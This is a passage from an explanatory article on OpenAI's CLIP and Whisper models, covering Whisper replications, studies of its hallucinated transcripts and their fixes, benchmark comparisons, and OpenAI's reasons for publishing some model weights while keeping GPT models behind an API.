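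OWSM (Open Whisper-style Speech Model), a project led by Carnegie Mellon University, tried to reproduce Whisper with open-source tools. It combined existing academic speech collections, totaling about 180,000 hours in its third version. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers cannot learn from such a mix why Whisper handles unfamiliar recordings, because OpenAI used uncurated material from the web.

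Ngo and colleagues gathered 3 million hours of English audio from the public internet, with 17 million transcripts, and filtered it down to 1 million hours. Many online transcripts come from older speech recognition software, and repeated lines are a sign of this. Dropping transcripts with repeated lines removed about 40% of the data and cut the smallest model's average error rate from 37.2% to 22.7%. The team used Whisper's architecture but had to write its own training code because OpenAI had not released any.

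The medium-sized OLMoASR model had an average error rate of 12.8% on 14 sets of short recordings, compared with 12.4% for Whisper's English-only model of the same size. On long recordings, the rates were 11.0% and 10.5%. The largest OLMoASR model scored 13.0% after training on 440,000 hours of audio and 12.6% after training on 680,000, compared with 12.2% for the first large Whisper model and 11.7% for large-v3. These comparisons of the largest models somewhat favor OLMoASR because it handles only English. OLMoASR outperformed OWSM, which supports the team's view that the data matter most.

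This replication is more independent than the CLIP copies trained on LAION's data, which LAION had filtered with CLIP itself. To find bad transcripts, Ngo and colleagues compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-made one for the same recording. They released the models, the code and the identifiers of the recordings, and recommended the data for academic research only.

### Sentences nobody spoke

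Whisper's decoder works partly as a language model, predicting which word is likely to come next. When the audio provides little information, the decoder can produce fluent text that matches nothing in the recording, which researchers call a hallucination. OpenAI gives a similar explanation in Whisper's model card and recommends against using the model in high-risk settings such as decision-making.

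In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text. In April and May 2023, they sent OpenAI's hosted Whisper service 13,140 segments of recorded interviews, averaging about ten seconds, from 437 people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tends to differ from one run to the next, they looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and were longer than the true wording, then checked these by hand.

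"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" found that Whisper had invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4% of those tested. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and longer pauses made inventions more likely. Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up medical condition or a false claim of authority. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the researchers found inventions by comparing two runs of Whisper on the same audio, which misses any that were identical in both.

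Five rival services invented nothing comparable on the same 187 segments, but the comparison was unfair because the team had selected segments on which Whisper failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, compared the six services on a broader sample of interviews from the same archive. Whisper invented text in at least 0.9% of segments, and the researchers again found no cases from the other services. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they are weak evidence about current versions of these services.

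Hospitals were already using Whisper. In October 2024 the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen engineers and researchers. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. According to Mei and colleagues, the reporters found that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had handled more than 7 million doctor visits for over 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems. The figures do not show how often the medical notes contained errors. OpenAI replied that it studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses such feedback in model updates, according to Fortune (2024).

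Audio without speech is a harder test, because the correct transcript is empty. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 without the automatic retries in OpenAI's software, the model produced words on 61.9% of clips of room noise and 97% of music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports text for 44% of clips of everyday sounds, even with OpenAI's standard no-speech filter on. The 1.4% comes from recordings of people talking, so these rates do not contradict it.

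### Who can repair the copies?

OpenAI can change its hosted service for every customer at once. When Koenecke and colleagues resubmitted the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, an improvement they attribute to updates made in late November. A downloaded copy changes only when its user updates it. One of the November updates added an option to the public code for skipping silence, but each user has to find it and turn it on.

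Some of OpenAI's protections are also in its software, not in the weights. The software can discard output when the model estimates that a clip probably contains no speech, and retry when a transcript looks too repetitive. A company that runs the weights on other software may lose these checks. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, offers none of the settings for them.

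Developers and researchers outside OpenAI have created their own fixes for Whisper's hallucinations. The simplest is to remove silence before transcription, which WhisperX does by default and faster-whisper offers as an option. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) instead compiled a list of Whisper's most common hallucinations and used it to clean finished transcripts. This method can miss hallucinations that aren't on the list and can delete phrases that someone really said.

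Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder's calculations while it runs. They first recorded its internal values on sounds without speech and compared the clips that produced text with those that did not. This gave them a few directions, B, in which the two groups differ most. During transcription they apply

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

where h is the list of values at one layer and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 the formula removes the whole part of h that lies along those directions. The model then gives a higher probability that the clip contains no speech, so the ordinary filter catches more inventions. In the version that makes the correction only when Whisper already suspects silence, the share of everyday sounds that yielded text fell from 44% to 8% for large-v3. Across the models and speech tests, however, word error rates rose by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, and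 the filter wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 10% of clips with real speech.

Retraining involves a similar trade-off. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version retrained for exact word timings, invented nothing harmful on the *Careless Whisper* recordings, though it repeated itself on ten of them. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of turbo whose training included sounds without speech. It produced words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on silent clips and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best version produced words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. But its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40, a serious drawback for anyone who chose Whisper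 for its range of languages.

Later models may have the same fault, since NVIDIA and the Distil-Whisper team both trained speech models on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that filtering out bad transcripts before training leaves the new model with no examples of audio that should produce no text. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only OpenAI's models and two Malay versions. Distil-Whisper's developers reported that their model invented text less often than Whisper on long recordings, and NVIDIA added non-speech audio to the training data of at least one model.

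Whoever runs a copy of Whisper has to fix its errors, and the right fix depends on the use. A hospital might flag doubtful passages for a person to check, while a subtitling service might accept a fix that drops a few quiet words. OpenAI cannot impose either choice, and it acknowledged in the model card that after release "it is impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

### Whisper among current models

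Whisper is no longer the most accurate open speech model. The table gives more results from the March 2026 leaderboard, which covered 86 open and commercial systems. The multilingual test averages results across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Open model | Error, short English clips | Speed | Error, five languages | Languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 3.83% | 14 |
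| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 3,330 | 4.81% | 25 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54 | 3.70% | 8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 4.81% | 99 |

Cohere's model had the lowest error rate of any system, open or commercial, on short English clips. On long English recordings, its error rate of 9.73% was the lowest among open models, compared with 11.2% for large-v3, but the best commercial service, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, reached 7.32%. Parakeet transcribes short clips more than 20 times as fast as large-v3. The leaderboard does not test what a model outputs when nobody is speaking.

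Some of the models that outperform Whisper were built from its weights. Voxtral, the best open model in the multilingual test, uses a retrained version of Whisper's encoder. Srivastav and colleagues found Whisper-type encoders in 32% of the open models.

The original also remains popular. In September 2026 Zolkepli put downloads of large-v3 from Hugging Face at about 4.6 million a month, compared with 568,000 for Parakeet. These counts overstate the number of users because they include repeated downloads by automated systems. Still, many people have a good reason to stay with Whisper, because Parakeet's better score on English doesn't help them if they need a language outside the 25 it supports.

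## Why did OpenAI publish these models and keep GPT behind an API?

OpenAI explained in some detail why it sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. It said what it hoped people would do with CLIP and Whisper, but not why it released these models and not others. Any explanation of the difference is therefore partly an inference from what the company did.

### The stated reasons

OpenAI first hesitated to publish a model's weights in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for disinformation or phishing emails. It published the smallest version first, with 124 million parameters, and then larger ones over nine months while it watched for abuse. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) wrote that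 it had seen no significant misuse and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full model.

OpenAI switched to an API with GPT-3 in June 2020 and gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organizations besides big companies could run such large models, so a hosted service would reach more people. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the service, whereas it could not change access to a published model. It reviewed every app before launch and was most wary of those that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject.

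OpenAI's aims for CLIP were academic. It wrote in the model card that it had built the model to learn what makes computer vision robust, and that it hoped researchers would study the model's capabilities and effects. OpenAI also intended Whisper to be used for "building useful applications", and hoped developers would add voice interfaces to many more products. It therefore expected commercial use of Whisper, though it had advised against commercial use of CLIP.

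OpenAI came closest to stating a general rule in its 2024 comment, where it cited CLIP and Whisper as evidence of its support for open-source AI and wrote that it releases its "flagship" models through APIs and products. It also listed reasons "many AI companies" publish weights, including brand, recruiting and attracting developers who improve the company's technology. OpenAI probably shared some of these motives, though it did not say so.

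### Did OpenAI withhold the models it thought people would misuse?

OpenAI published CLIP and Whisper despite identifying risks in both, so risk alone doesn't explain why it kept GPT behind an API. It had found racial and gender disparities in CLIP's output before publishing the model, and it ruled out surveillance only in the model card. In Whisper's model card, it warned that cheap transcription could help people build or expand surveillance systems, and that the model might be able to recognize individual speakers.

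OpenAI argued that CLIP and Whisper added little to what people could already do. CLIP picked the right celebrity from 1,000 candidates 43.3% of the time, which OpenAI called "not competitive when compared to widely available production level models". In Whisper's model card, OpenAI said it expected that the cost of transcription was not what limited surveillance projects. These are claims about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can do with existing tools. GPT-3 looks riskier by this standard, because nobody could download a comparable text generator in 2020.

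The argument about CLIP is based on a measurement, while the one about Whisper is only an expectation. Neither argument covers discrimination, such as CLIP's tendency to classify photographs of Black people into non-human categories.

There is better evidence that an API gives a company some control. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and cut off their access. As OpenAI points out, hackers with the weights could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't see them. But this happened years after OpenAI decided to keep GPT-3 behind an API, so it supports the reasoning for that decision but doesn't show how much that reasoning mattered to OpenAI at the time.

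### Were the GPT models simply too large?

OpenAI was right that few people could have run the full GPT-3. At 16 bits each, its 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, so they would have needed nine of the 40 GB A100 graphics cards that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The largest CLIP model takes up about 1.2 GB and the largest Whisper model 3.1 GB, so either fits on an ordinary gaming card.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and published none of them, though the smallest had 125 million parameters, fewer than the first Vision Transformer version of CLIP. Size may explain why an API was useful to customers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't release the versions small enough to run on a laptop.

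### DALL-E and the difference between recognizing and generating

DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model, is the closest comparison to CLIP. OpenAI announced the two models on the same day and trained both on images paired with text. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered them together in *Tell Me a Picture*.

DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, generates an image from a caption by predicting 1,024 codes one after another. A separate network, the image tokenizer, turns those codes into pixels. It can also compress a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, each one of 8,192 possible values. In February 2021 OpenAI published the tokenizer but not the network that predicts the codes. With the tokenizer alone, a user can compress and rebuild an existing image but cannot make one from a caption.

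For most of the examples in its DALL-E announcement, OpenAI generated 512 pictures per caption with DALL-E and used CLIP to select the best 32. It released CLIP but not DALL-E. Hardware requirements don't explain the difference, since DALL-E's weights would take up 24 GB at 16 bits and fit on one A100.

The obvious remaining difference is that CLIP scores a picture the user already has, while DALL-E makes new ones. OpenAI did not say it used this distinction to decide what to release, but doing so would make sense, because a generator can be used to flood the internet with fakes, as was feared with GPT-2, and can also be the basis of many products. However, OpenAI's releases up to 2022 follow this distinction only loosely.

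| Model | Announced | Parameters | Output | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Text | All weights, in stages |
| Jukebox | April 2020 | Over 5 billion | Music | Weights |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Text | No weights |
| CLIP | January 2021 | Up to 623 million | Match scores | Weights, in stages |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | 12 billion | Images | Image tokenizer only |
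| GLIDE | December 2021 | 3.5 billion | Images | A smaller, filtered version |
| Whisper | September 2022 | 1.55 billion | Transcripts | Weights |

Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI published just before it launched the API, is a clear exception. With GLIDE, an image generator that came between DALL-E and DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept the full model private and published a smaller one, with 300 million parameters, trained on data filtered to remove pictures of people, violence and hate symbols. A company that cared only about sales could have published the small model without this filtering, so GLIDE is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously when deciding how to release image generators.

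### What the paid speech models suggest about revenue

Revenue was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for the GPT-3 API, and the motive predates the API. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its technology to cover computing costs, a passage TechTalks quoted in its coverage of GPT-3. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, which would have been worth little if anyone could download the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had gone from withholding a text generator for fear of misuse to selling one. Earning revenue and preventing misuse are compatible motives, and because an API brings in money and also gives OpenAI control, we can't separate the two in the case of GPT-3.

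In March 2023 OpenAI began selling transcription with Whisper large-v2, a model anyone could already download, at $0.006 a minute. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI justified the service by noting that the open model "can also be hard to run". According to the news site Mezha, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that releasing the model "was not enough to cause the whole developer ecosystem to build around it". But he was promoting the paid version, and programmers had been adapting the free one since its first week. The service showed that OpenAI could publish a model and still charge for running it, though rivals could offer the same model for less.

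In March 2025, OpenAI launched its next speech models, gpt-4o-transcribe and the smaller gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, only through its API. OpenAI's *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) reported fewer errors than Whisper in every language tested, and VentureBeat described the new models as meant to supersede Whisper. Hallucination is Whisper's worst fault, and OpenAI said a December 2025 update to the smaller model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper large-v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. People who run Whisper's open weights did not get this improvement.

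OpenAI's stated reason for not releasing the new models was their size. Jeff Harris, who worked on the product at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that they were "much bigger than Whisper" and would not run on a laptop. Size may have been a real consideration, but five months later OpenAI published a language model with 117 billion parameters, which is also too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

By 2025 OpenAI was also selling voice tools for call centers and meeting notes, so free weights would have competed with its own product. In May 2026 it reused the Whisper name for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, a live transcription model that *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced for API customers. GPT-Transcribe followed in July at $0.0045 a minute. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that it had an error rate of 3.31% in an independent test, which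 placed it behind models from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells customers to keep using the hosted Whisper if they depend on its ready-made subtitle files. The most recent Whisper model with open weights is turbo, from September 2024.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI published a model when it was not selling that kind of model and thought the release would add little to existing risks. It sold no image recognition when it released CLIP in January 2021 and no transcription when it released Whisper in September 2022. DALL-E fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI had no image business in early 2021 either and still withheld the model. But DALL-E was related to GPT-3, and the worry about misuse was greater than with CLIP.

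### The YouTube report

In April 2024 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had built Whisper when it was running short of English text for training. According to the report, a team used the model to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. Some employees had discussed whether this would break YouTube's rules.

If the report is right, it explains why OpenAI wanted a transcriber that could handle varied, noisy recordings. It explains much less about why the company gave the model away, since OpenAI could have kept Whisper private and still used it to prepare training data. Publishing it let competitors turn video into training text the same way. At most, the report suggests that OpenAI had less need to sell Whisper because the model had already paid for itself inside the company.

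### From "we were wrong" to gpt-oss

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or methods when it released the model in March 2023. When The Verge asked about the company's earlier openness, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, answered, "We were wrong." He argued that publishing AI would become unwise as it grew more powerful, but said that competition was at the time a more important reason for secrecy than safety. His remarks are unusually direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but they concern GPT-4, and OpenAI published Whisper large-v3 eight months later.

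The company's position on language models changed after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a strong reasoning model in January 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Fortune, 2025), but added that not all his colleagues agreed. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap gave a commercial reason in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), saying that customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

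In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 GB. Both carry the Apache 2.0 license, which is permissive like the MIT license but also grants patent rights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a much stricter safety test than any OpenAI reported for CLIP or Whisper. OpenAI retrained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, until it no longer refused dangerous requests. Even then, the model did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk.

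OpenAI's stated aims included widening access for small organizations and poorer countries and spreading American open models. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) presented the release as a challenge to US and Chinese rivals. That interpretation came from outside OpenAI, but Altman's remark after DeepSeek's success supports it. The release also showed that OpenAI doesn't always withhold large models or text generators. But it still withheld the weights of its best models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

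OpenAI's open release of April 2026 was closer to CLIP and Whisper. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a model that finds names, bank account numbers and similar details so users can remove them. The model labels existing text instead of writing new text, and it uses 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters at a time. OpenAI licensed it under Apache 2.0 and, unlike CLIP, explicitly intended it for commercial use. Open weights have a practical advantage over an API here, because a hospital can remove patients' names before any text leaves its computers.

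OpenAI's list of releases from July to November 2026 describes none of them as open-weight. In late November, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asked for the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How open were CLIP and Whisper?

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, ranks ways to release an AI system from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. GPT-3 is available through an API, while CLIP and Whisper are downloadable, one step short of fully open. Solaiman describes a trade-off in which each step toward openness lets more outsiders examine a system but leaves the developer with less control over its use.

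Under the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, a system counts as open source only if its developer publishes the weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* overstates the data requirement by saying that developers must publish the training data. They may withhold data they cannot legally share if they describe it in detail.

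CLIP and Whisper both fail the definition because OpenAI did not publish their training code. The European Open Source AI Index, a database run by researchers in the Netherlands, also lists Whisper's data sources as not fully documented. CLIP comes closer on data, since Meta could rebuild the collection method from the paper, but the definition also requires developers to disclose where their data came from.

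Critics use "open-washing" for taking credit for openness while withholding what others need to check the work. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse made this criticism in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), and pointed out that the label now has legal value because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. That incentive did not exist when OpenAI released CLIP and Whisper. Criticism of OpenAI's wording is fairer. The company announced in 2022 that it was "open-sourcing" Whisper, and still calls it "our open source Whisper V2 model" in its API documentation. In its defense, the 2022 announcement specified what the release contained, and the definition of open-source AI came two years later. OpenAI used the more accurate "open-weight" for gpt-oss.

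Partial release still helps researchers. Outsiders needed only the weights to trace Stable Diffusion's copying to CLIP's embeddings, or to suppress Whisper's hallucinations by changing its internal values. Tracing a fault to particular images or recordings would also require the training data. Publishing that data could have exposed OpenAI to copyright claims, and LAION's links to abuse images show that a public dataset can itself cause harm. These objections hardly apply to the training code, which OpenAI could have published without revealing any images or recordings.
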